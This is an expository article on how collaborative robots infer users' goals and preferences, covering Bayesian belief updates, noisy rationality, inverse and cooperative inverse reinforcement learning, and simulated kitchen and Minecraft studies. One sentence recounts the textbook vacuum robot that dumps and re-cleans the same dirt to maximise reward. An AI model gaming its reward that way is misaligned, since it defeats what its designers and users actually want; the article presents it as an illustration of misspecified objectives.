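# Value alignment in collaborative robots: why a robot must infer and adapt to its users' objectives during work

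## Collaborative robots and the argument for inferring what users want

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is built to work close to people without a fence between them. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, describes it as sharing a workspace with a human operator so that the two can carry out "a previously defined task" at the same time. Traditional industrial robots are fast and strong enough to injure anyone within reach, so factories keep people away while they are running. A cobot is lighter and slower, lifts less, and limits the force it exerts if it bumps into someone.

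J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the first cobots in 1996. Those machines had no motive power of their own: the worker pushed the load and the cobot steered it. Modern cobots move by themselves. They made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that companies installed worldwide in 2023, according to IFR's *How robots work alongside humans*, a summary from the International Federation of Robotics. The reason for taking the fence away appears in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. People are good at imprecise problems, robots offer precision, power and endurance, and some jobs need both. (The word itself is falling out of official use. As Packaging News' *What's in a name?* reports, the 2025 safety standard reserves "collaborative" for the application, since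 the same arm can be harmless with a sponge in its gripper and dangerous with a blade.)

A person working next to a robot has views about how the job should go and leaves most of them unspoken, a problem that a fenced robot hardly has. Researchers use the term value alignment for making a robot's objective match that of the people it serves, where the objective is everything the user wants from the work. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, want collaborative robots to fit into human workflows by "successfully inferring and adapting to their users' objectives as they go". This is a demanding requirement. Many roboticists would do something simpler, and some of them have experiments that support their approach.

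### What a user can want

The most obvious thing to infer is the user's goal, meaning what they are trying to do next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a person who asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The person could be making pasta or rice. The robot infers that pasta is more likely and fetches it, and the person tips it into the pot. This confirms the pasta, but the sauce could still be red or white.

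People who agree on a robot's goal can still disagree about how it should reach that goal. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table. The person sitting there may object that the arm tilts the mug so far that coffee will spill, or may just want the mug carried closer to the table. Anyone would consider spilling a mistake, but the right height is a matter of taste that only the person at the table knows. Differences in how a robot does a task affect more than comfort. The research review in *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they significantly affected how efficiently people and robots worked together.

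Users who share the same goals can also trade them off differently. In a simulated mission in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), a soldier searches a town for gunmen, and a robot adviser recommends whether to send an armoured robot in first. Sending it protects the soldier's health but takes time. Everyone would like the search to be quick and safe, but people differ over how much extra time they would accept to avoid a given risk.

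Users may also care about who does which job and who decides. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had people and a robot fetch and assemble kits of Lego parts under three arrangements: the person allocated all the tasks, chose only their own and left the rest to the robot, or left the whole allocation to the robot.

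These four are easy to confuse, and a finding about one may not hold for another. For example, someone might gladly let a robot assign the tasks but still be irritated every time by how high it carries the mug.

### The argument, step by step

Even a robot whose programmers gave it no explicit objective acts on one. Losey and colleagues make this point about impedance control, the most common way of handling human contact with a robot arm. The arm gives way like a spring when a person pushes it, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. That path is the best one by some measure of what matters in the task, so an arm that always returns to it acts as if that measure were correct, whatever the person meant by the push. Such a robot is called fixed, because its makers set its objective or plan beforehand and nothing its user does will revise it. The point is easy to establish,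 since one can always invent a measure by which a given path is best, but it shows that a robot can't be neutral about how to do a task. If the robot carries a mug, for example, its program determines how high it holds the mug, even if the programmer never thought about the height.

The next step in the argument is that users differ, and that the same user differs from task to task and even from day to day, which Losey and colleagues take as a premise. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, offer some support from industry. In assembly work, they note, the tolerances and completion times are well defined, but many of the details depend on the individual mechanic's preference. In their pilot studies, however, people followed a limited number of "dominant" strategies, even though a job might allow a very large number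 of action sequences. So users do differ, but perhaps in fewer ways than stronger versions of the argument suggest.

Users can also change what they want in the middle of a job. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a mason laying bricks while a robot mixes cement and brings sand and water. When a rainstorm stops the outdoor work, the crew goes inside to put up drywall. The water is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar would be worse than useless.

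The third premise is that people cannot or will not state everything they want beforehand. Speech is sometimes impractical, as it is for the mason on that building site, where the machinery is loud and everyone is wearing hearing protection. People may also struggle to put what they want into words, or may state it wrongly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger of stating it wrongly with a textbook example of a vacuum robot. Its designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt, so it earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Finally, specifying everything sometimes takes more effort than it saves. Anyone who had to specify a mug's height, angle and route before every trip would rather carry the mug themselves.

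The theoretical papers mostly assume an answer to the empirical question of how often these obstacles arise in real work. Fisac and colleagues, for instance, stipulate that the cook in their simulated kitchen "cannot or will not" name the recipe. Progress in robotics could also weaken this premise more than the others, now that robots can take instructions in ordinary language.

The fourth premise is that a wrong objective does harm. The mason's helper wastes time and materials. The fixed arm wastes the person's effort, because each push corrects it only for the moment and the person has to push again. A wrong objective can also reduce trust. When Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a robot that always went for the objectively better target and ignored its user, the team's performance was the highest possible by definition, but users trusted the robot less. In the search mission, the harm is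 to safety, because an adviser that gives too much weight to time will send a soldier into a building unprotected when that soldier would rather have waited.

On this argument, a robot should therefore treat its user's objective as unknown and learn it from what the user does during the work. Behaviour is an attractive source of evidence because people produce it anyway. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) notes how much of this evidence there is. A person who shoves a robot away reveals something about what they want beyond that one movement, and so does a person who switches it off in a panic. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence, since somebody must have taken the trouble to line them up.

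Learning what people want is different from coming to want it. Someone's behaviour in the morning may show that they want coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody needs a robot that wants coffee. In their formulation, the robot always aims to do well by the person and updates its estimate of what that involves.

The argument is weakest in the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Even if a wrong objective may have serious consequences, watching the user may be a poor or needlessly elaborate way to correct it.

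### Four rival answers

The cheapest alternative is to **set a good default**. Its defenders argue that most people want roughly the same thing from a given task, so designers should measure it once across many users and build it in. Bhat and Shi found some support for this. When their robot started from an estimate averaged over earlier participants, adapting to each individual did not seem to improve trust or team performance. When it started without one, adapting did raise trust. A defender of defaults can accept both results and conclude that designers should spend their money on finding the average.

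A second camp would have users state what they want. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated household tasks in which the robot receives a task and a preference as two pieces of text. For example, the task might be to put a mug on the table and the preference to turn its handle outward. They define a preference as something that constrains how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal, and they cover only preferences that can be put into words. The robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models currently struggle with stated preferences unless they get extra training on them. If they could follow such instructions, inferring preferences from behaviour would seem unnecessary.

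A robot can also combine what a person says with what it sees them do. The Italian dinner example comes from a system that uses a person's vague opening request to interpret their actions, and their actions to narrow down the request. It asks a question only when it is uncertain enough about the goal to justify the interruption. To keep the robot from pestering the person, Ghose and colleagues make the penalty for interrupting jump after each question and then fall with time.

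The third answer is to **let the robot lead**. Scheduling under tight time limits is computationally hard. An algorithm can find a nearly optimal schedule in seconds, while a person would take longer to produce a worse one, and workers may value being on an efficient team more than having a say in its schedule. Gombolay and colleagues hypothesised that people would like partial control best, but their participants preferred to let the robot allocate the tasks. This answer accepts that users have wants, and adds that they may want not to have to decide. *Improving through Interaction* reports contrary research on robots that physically assist people, in which users felt that the robot's full autonomy reduced their own agency. Whether people want to be led probably depends a good deal on the task, such as whether the robot is scheduling their work or helping them eat.

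Finally, a robot can **let people adapt to it**. Nikolaidis and colleagues reason that a robot may have information its partner lacks, in which case following the partner's first preference serves neither of them well. One of their robots helps a user clear two bottles from a table. The user steers towards the left bottle, but the robot's program rates the right one as the better choice, for instance because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot starts by moving straight ahead and watches how the user responds. If the user switches to the right bottle, the robot continues towards it, and if the user insists on the left, the robot gives way. This is a serious challenge to the view that the user's objective is fixed and the robot only has to discover it, since here the robot's own actions help to change that objective. The robot still has to infer how willing the user is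 to change course.

### Reward functions and beliefs

To infer an objective, a robot needs some way of writing one down. The usual device is a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes or actions. For the mug it might be

reward = −(w₁ × tilt) − (w₂ × height above the table)

Tilt and height are features, which are measurable aspects of the task. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts. A person who worries about spills has a large w₁, and one who wants the mug kept low has a large w₂. Losey and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum like this and subtract a penalty for the human's effort, so a robot that relies on the human to push it scores badly. Once the weights are known, the robot can calculate which path to take, but only the user knows them.

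The robot therefore keeps a belief, which in this field just means a set of probabilities over the possible objectives. The probabilities it starts with are its prior. Each time the user acts, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(objective | action) = P(action | objective) × P(objective) / P(action)

The robot multiplies each objective's previous probability by how likely the observed action would be if that objective were the true one, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With only two candidate objectives, odds are easier to use because the rescaling drops out and each observation multiplies the odds by a single factor.

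Suppose a robot in a kitchen thinks a person is equally likely to be making a pasta dinner or a rice dinner. The person gets out the large pot, which is three times as likely if they are making pasta. The odds in favor of pasta are now 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The person then picks tomatoes rather than peas, which is also three times as likely if they are making pasta. This raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

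The result also depends on the starting odds. If the robot had started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of rice, the same two steps would only have brought the odds to even. The second step changes the odds only because it adds new information. A step that follows automatically from the one before it, or that both dinners need equally, such as washing one's hands, leaves the odds unchanged.

### Noisy rationality

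The figure "three times as likely" has to come from somewhere. It comes from a model of how people choose. One could assume that they always take the best available action, but then a single slip would rule out the true objective for good. Most of the work discussed here assumes noisy rationality instead: people usually, but not always, choose what serves their objective best. In the standard formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to an exponential of its value:

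P(action | objective) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that objective)

The coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows towards infinity, their chance of making a mistake falls towards zero.

In the kitchen, say that the large pot is worth 1.1 units more than the small one to somebody making pasta, and 1.1 units less to somebody making rice, and that tomatoes and peas differ in the same way. With β = 1, a person making pasta takes the large pot 75% of the time and a person making rice takes it 25% of the time, which gives the ratio of three. Other values of β lead the robot to very different conclusions from the same two steps:

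| β | Chance of taking the better option | Odds for pasta after two steps | Probability of pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 75% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81 to 1 | 99% |

A robot can be nearly certain or completely undecided on the same evidence, depending on how reliably it assumes people pursue their objectives. Its designers often set this number by convention. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating people's reliability is worse than underestimating it. A robot that overestimates it treats people's mistakes as deliberate and becomes confident in the wrong objective, whereas one that underestimates it mostly just stays uncertain for longer. The paper advises erring on the low side when no good estimate is available. It is better still to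 measure people's reliability by asking them to pursue an objective the robot already knows and seeing how closely they stick to it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. The kitchen example is a very small case, with two candidate objectives. Bhat and Shi consider a continuous range of candidates, but only one number is unknown, the weight a participant puts on the soldier's health, because they set the weight on time to one minus that. Each time the participant accepts or rejects the robot's advice, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief about the weight up or down.

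A robot can also infer what a person wants from behaviour other than demonstrations of the task. Jeon and colleagues show how to treat different kinds of behaviour as noisily rational choices by specifying which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. For example, a person can press the robot's off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's movement so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the movement the robot had planned. Someone who presses the switch has therefore ranked the first movement above the second, and the robot can update its belief about the reward function accordingly. The same method applies to corrections by hand and spoken instructions. However, if the designers list the wrong options, the robot will draw a confident conclusion from a choice the person never faced.

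Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and more observation does not always help. A worker who fetches screws one at a time may like a clear bench or may simply plan badly, and a robot that brought the whole box would annoy the worker in the first case but be welcome in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people want from how badly they pursue it, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. The robot therefore needs an assumption about human rationality that does not come from the behaviour itself. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Every robot that relies on it will misread people whose mistakes follow a pattern, though Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to real behaviour still improved the inferences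 in such cases.

Ordinary IRL also assumes that the person acts efficiently and alone, as though no robot were watching. This assumption is poorly suited to a robot that is supposed to be a colleague. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted help would slow down and show the robot where the spare coffee is kept. They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which the person and robot share an objective that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to make it easy to infer.

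## A kitchen robot that starts with the wrong recipe in mind

Fisac and colleagues used CIRL to work out how a robot should interpret a person who is trying to make their objective clear. Their test case is ChefWorld, a small simulated kitchen in which a person cooks with a robot that initially favours the wrong dish. The person never names the dish, so the robot has to infer it from what the person chops and what they leave alone.

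### The parts of the game

CIRL models the job as a game between two players on the same side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by its parts, each of which has a simple counterpart in the kitchen.

| Part | Meaning | In ChefWorld |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How far the spinach, tomatoes and bread have got |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Both can slice and chop, the person can also wait, and only the robot can purée and toast |
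| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Chopping whole tomatoes leaves chopped tomatoes |
| Θ | The possible objectives, of which only the person knows the true one | Soup and salad |
| r | The reward function, which both players share | The team scores only if it makes the dish the person wants |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and objectives | Nothing ready yet, and salad more likely than soup |
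| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Dinner now is worth more than dinner in an hour |

ChefWorld has three ingredients, which can be in only 18 combinations of states. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Since only the robot can toast, the person cannot finish either dish alone.

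The person and the robot both see everything that happens on the counter, and the only hidden information is the recipe, which the person knows. Their shared reward is enough to give the person a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If only their own two items counted, they should make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this at face value will infer a fairly strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

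Someone who makes the two paperclips is literal, because they only pursue the objective. Someone who makes one of each is pedagogic, because they also choose actions that show the robot the objective. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

### How the choice rule and the belief update fit together

In Fisac and colleagues' model, the person is noisily rational. They are more likely to choose an action with a higher value, Q, and β sets how reliably they do so. Q is the best result the team can expect if the person takes that action now. It depends on the state of the counter, the robot's latest move, the recipe the person wants and the robot's current belief. The person is pedagogic because Q depends on that belief. An action that leaves the robot better informed makes it more useful later, which raises Q and makes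 the person more likely to choose that action.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the likelihoods from the person's choice rule. It then picks the move with the highest expected Q, averaged over the recipes according to its belief. Unlike the person, it makes no random errors. The person sees the robot's move before choosing their own, since people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving.

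What remains is to calculate Q, which obeys a recursion:

Q now = reward now + γ × expected Q at the next step

Planners normally solve such an equation backwards, starting at the end, where it is obvious whether the meal is right, and working towards the beginning one step at a time. This is harder here because the value of the next step depends on what the robot will believe by then, which depends on how it interprets the person's action. The right interpretation depends on how the person chooses, and the person chooses according to Q. So at every step the calculation has to find a fixed point, meaning a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

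The spinach example illustrates what agreement means. Suppose the robot treats waiting as a sign that the person wants soup. Someone who wants soup should then wait, while someone who wants salad should chop the spinach at once to avoid being misunderstood. Because these two people behave differently, the robot's interpretation of waiting is correct. What an action reveals depends on everything else the person might have done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this as a distinctive feature of these games.

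### Stopping the regress

This kind of reasoning can continue forever: the robot has a belief about the recipe, the person has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief about that one, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the person and the robot coordinate perfectly before the person learns the objective. A single planner can then choose both strategies. For example, it can tell the person to wait if the recipe is soup and chop spinach if it is salad, and tell the robot to interpret those actions accordingly. The method also requires the person to be perfectly rational, but few cooks are, and even fewer have coordinated with a robot beforehand.

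Fisac and colleagues instead assume that the person can work out the robot's belief from its behaviour, and treat any errors in this as part of the noise in the person's choices. The model then contains only one belief, the robot's belief about the recipe, which both players know. The approach comes from psychological research on how people teach one another, but here the cook mainly wants to make dinner and teaches the robot only as far as this helps.

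Some researchers have tried to do without this strong assumption. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues give their simulated person 100 guesses at what the robot currently believes and keep the guesses that best fit the robot's moves. In their own version of ChefWorld, the robot became more confident of the true recipe than under three earlier methods. But the person's estimate was slow to settle on the robot's actual belief, taking about 260 steps at β = 1 and about 80 at β = 10.

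There may also be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious convention, but the reverse works equally well if both players follow it. If the person follows one convention and the robot the other, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out. The model does not explain how they do this, so the designers have to choose a convention and hope that users find it natural.

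### Soup or salad

In the example that Fisac and colleagues describe, the person wants soup, but the robot initially thinks salad is more likely. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and sliced bread, so the robot can't tell which one the person wants by watching them prepare these ingredients. Puréeing the tomatoes would indicate soup, but only the robot can do that. The person's only task that differs between the recipes is chopping spinach, which suggests salad, so they can show that they want soup only by not chopping it.

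In the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as though the robot already knew the recipe. Someone making salad could then wait and leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting fits salad nearly as well as soup. The robot continues to favour salad, and the meal fails. A pragmatic robot takes into account that the person knows it is unsure. Someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach, so the robot infers that the person wants soup, and the team completes the recipe. The person does the same things in both versions, and only the robot's interpretation differs.

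What waiting means depends on the situation, however. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied a kitchen where a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The robot begins with the meat, which both dishes need. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich waits. They could start on the bread, but soup needs bread too, so the robot might draw the wrong conclusion. By waiting, they show that they don't want soup. A robot therefore has to calculate what each action means in the situation at hand, because designers can't give it a fixed list of gestures and their meanings.

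### Success rates with four recipes

Fisac and colleagues also ran ChefWorld with four recipes and a robot that initially considered them equally likely. They compared a literal person and robot with a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot. The figures are the share of meals that came out right.

| Simulated person | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
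| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The paper's main result is the 46% and 97% at β = 5. At β = 1, neither pair does much better than choosing one of the four recipes at random. This counts less against the method than it might seem to, because β = 1 describes an extremely careless cook. A correct meal is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so a cook with β = 1 who had to choose between guaranteed success and guaranteed failure would choose failure 27% of the time, compared with less than 1% at β = 5. Real cooks are presumably closer to β = 5 when the choice is this clear, though perhaps not for subtle choices that depend on how a robot will interpret a pause.

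A more serious limitation is that every person in these experiments was simulated. Fisac and colleagues write that value alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", but their evidence comes from calculations. The simulated person also follows the same formula that the pragmatic robot uses to interpret that person's actions. A robot with a perfect model of its user ought to do well, so the 97% is best seen as an upper limit on what it could achieve with real people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a later paper on assistants that converse with their users, makes the test harder by deliberately giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated users it meets.

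The two cases also differ in both the robot and the person. In the 97% case the robot is pragmatic and the person is teaching it, while in the 46% case neither is true, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot.

### A signal or a pause

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the risk in reading meaning into people's behaviour. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 20% to soup and 80% to salad, and the person waits.

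A literal robot might hold that a person waits half the time if they want soup and 40% of the time if they want salad. The two likelihoods are so close that the wait hardly matters:

soup = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 24%

A pragmatic robot expects anyone who wants salad to chop the spinach promptly. It might put the probability of waiting at 0.9 for soup and 0.1 for salad:

soup = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

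If the person was signalling, the pragmatic robot has learned from one turn what the literal robot would need many turns to learn. But perhaps the person wants salad and paused to answer the phone. The pause is then no evidence, and the probability of soup should have stayed at 20%. The literal robot's estimate is off by four percentage points. The pragmatic robot now considers soup more than twice as likely as salad and may purée the tomatoes, which can't be undone.

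Errors of this kind are generally serious. *MindZero* (2026), which tests a helper in a simulated block-building task, describes the same dilemma. A helper that infers the goal late has little time to be useful, but a premature wrong guess incurs a large penalty because the helper works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course.

Allowing for both kinds of people would probably help the robot here, although a similar approach did not help when researchers tried it on real people's behaviour. If the robot treats the person as equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, it can average the likelihoods, which gives 0.7 for soup and 0.25 for salad. The probability of soup then rises to 41%, and a well-designed robot would probably hold off on the purée.

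### Why a literal robot is the safer choice

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is a worse mistake to interpret a teacher literally or to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. They proved that the answer doesn't depend on the task, although one would expect it to.

Let H₀ be a literal person and R₀ the robot that does best with that person, which is the literal robot. Let H₁ be a pedagogic person, defined as someone who does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Let R₁ be the robot that does best with H₁, which is the pragmatic robot. If U(H, R) is the payoff that person and robot share, the proof takes three lines:

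1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best possible robot for H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best possible robot for H₀.

It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), meaning that a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who is not teaching. This holds in any game where the players share a payoff, even if people aren't rational or don't teach well, so long as their teaching does no harm.

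The proof ranks the pairs but gives no indication of how far apart they are, and a designer who is unsure about the user needs to know that too. Malik and colleagues had already simulated all four pairs in a kitchen with four recipes. These are their success rates when the person is noisily rational and the robot's designers allowed for noise:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 75% | 97% |
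| Literal person | 48% | 41% |

This is the order that Milli and Dragan later proved. But the pragmatic robot gains 22 points with people who teach and loses only about 7 with people who don't, so on these figures it would be the better choice if more than about a quarter of users taught. The literal robot is safer in that its worst case is better, but that doesn't make it better on average.

The table also separates the person's contribution from the robot's, which the ChefWorld figures had combined. Even with a literal robot, success rises from 48% to 75% when the person teaches. Another literal robot in the same simulations, whose designers had assumed perfectly rational people, reached 97% with the same noisy teachers, matching the pragmatic robot. Much of the benefit that ChefWorld seemed to show for a clever robot may come from a cooperative person.

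### What people's demonstrations showed

Experiments can test whether people do teach and whether a robot can tell. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, over tiles of three colours. Each colour could either be safe or lose the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

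One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that another person would watch the demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would be added to their own. Participants in the second group tried to teach. They were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once, which wastes time for anyone who only wants to reach the goal. The researchers then gave all the demonstrations to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and each had to guess the reward function.

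As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that being pragmatic brought no benefit. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot did better, as it had in ChefWorld. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model of them, even though the model came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

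Part of the explanation is that some people who are asked to teach don't do so as the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were not asked to teach, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

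Milli and Dragan then tried a compromise, a robot that treats people as partly literal and partly pedagogic. The blended model predicted people's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about what they wanted did not improve. They show with a small counterexample that better prediction can even make inference worse. In kitchen terms, suppose nine people cook. Three want soup, and two of them reach for tomatoes while one waits. Six want salad, and four of them reach for spinach while two wait. An accurate model has a third of each group waiting, so a robot that starts from even odds learns nothing from a wait. A worse model, in which two thirds of the salad-makers wait, leads the robot to infer from a wait that salad is twice as likely as soup. That is correct, since two of the three people who waited wanted salad. The model's error happens to cancel out the robot's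 mistaken assumption that the dishes are equally popular.

This is good evidence against assuming that people teach in the prescribed way, but the setting differs from a shared kitchen. The participants demonstrated a route for another person to watch afterwards. They never saw a learner misunderstand them, so they could not correct the misunderstanding, whereas the person in ChefWorld watches the robot at every turn.

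A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues comes closer, and its results are more favourable to the pragmatic robot. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one literal and one pragmatic, choosing among two to five recipes that each took only two steps to finish. Across all trials the pragmatic robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes but no different with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. However, the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and these labels may have influenced both how they behaved and which robot they liked. Many reported acting the same way with both. One described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot, which suggests that some people teach without being asked. Ten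 of the twelve had a technical background, so this may be less common among other people.

### From four recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

For several years the main obstacle to using CIRL was computation. The original method plans over rules that assign an action to every possible objective, which here means every recipe. With four actions and four recipes there are 256 rules for the person alone, and each additional recipe quadruples that number. Malik and colleagues saw that most of this work is unnecessary. Because the person knows the recipe and the planner has the robot's response to each action, the planner can calculate the person's choice directly and ignore the other rules. With three recipes, this cut the planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four, the older method ran out of memory and the new one took less than 0.2 seconds.

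In more recent theory, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* finds that, for the class of games it considers, the players reach the fixed point after a single round of reasoning. That round goes from a robot that interprets an expert literally, to a person who teaches that robot, to a robot that expects such teaching. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study players who interact repeatedly and have to learn to cooperate. They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this case. Over many rounds of play, the pair's average payoff approaches at least 63% of what the best joint plan would have earned.

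Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled up the task to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. In their version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement-learning method called PPO failed at this. Early in training, almost everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build next to nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant chooses one. With the same simulated builder,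 the best PPO assistant contributed 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero contributed 27%. The builder needed 200 block changes when working alone and 158 when working with AssistanceZero.

The quality of the assistant depended heavily on which simulated builder it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, half the time with an experienced player helping, and compared several models with the recordings. Models that assume people choose nearly optimally, including an approximation of the noisy rationality used in ChefWorld, predicted real actions poorly, built much faster than people do, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from a model that combines imitation of the recordings with some planning. The researchers held this model fixed and trained the assistant to respond to it, so their method drops the ChefWorld calculation, in which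 person and robot each allow for the other's reasoning. If people teach a helper in some particular way, the assistant can learn this only from the recordings.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They were most impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it would remove the others by itself.

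This is much stronger evidence than ChefWorld that a machine can infer a complicated goal from real people's actions quickly enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence that inference is the right approach, because every participant had a complete blueprint that never changed, and the experiment did not let them show it to the helper, as people outside the laboratory would.

In everyday work, people often have no fixed plan and decide what they want as they go along. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, and only later mentions that it must contain no dairy. ChefWorld cannot represent this shopper because its designers list the possible recipes in advance. Ma and colleagues instead use a language model to propose goals in words, drop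 the unlikely ones and rank the rest as the conversation continues. In tests with simulated users on shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of their system matched or beat systems that kept no list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost per round.

Their most informative result comes from a side experiment with 30 multiple-choice questions. Their ranking method found the correct answer every time when it was guaranteed to be among the candidates, but accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for the simpler methods, when the language model had to generate the candidates itself. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, so a robot that knows only about soup and salad cannot infer that a person wants stew.

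## A shared task list, with and without prediction

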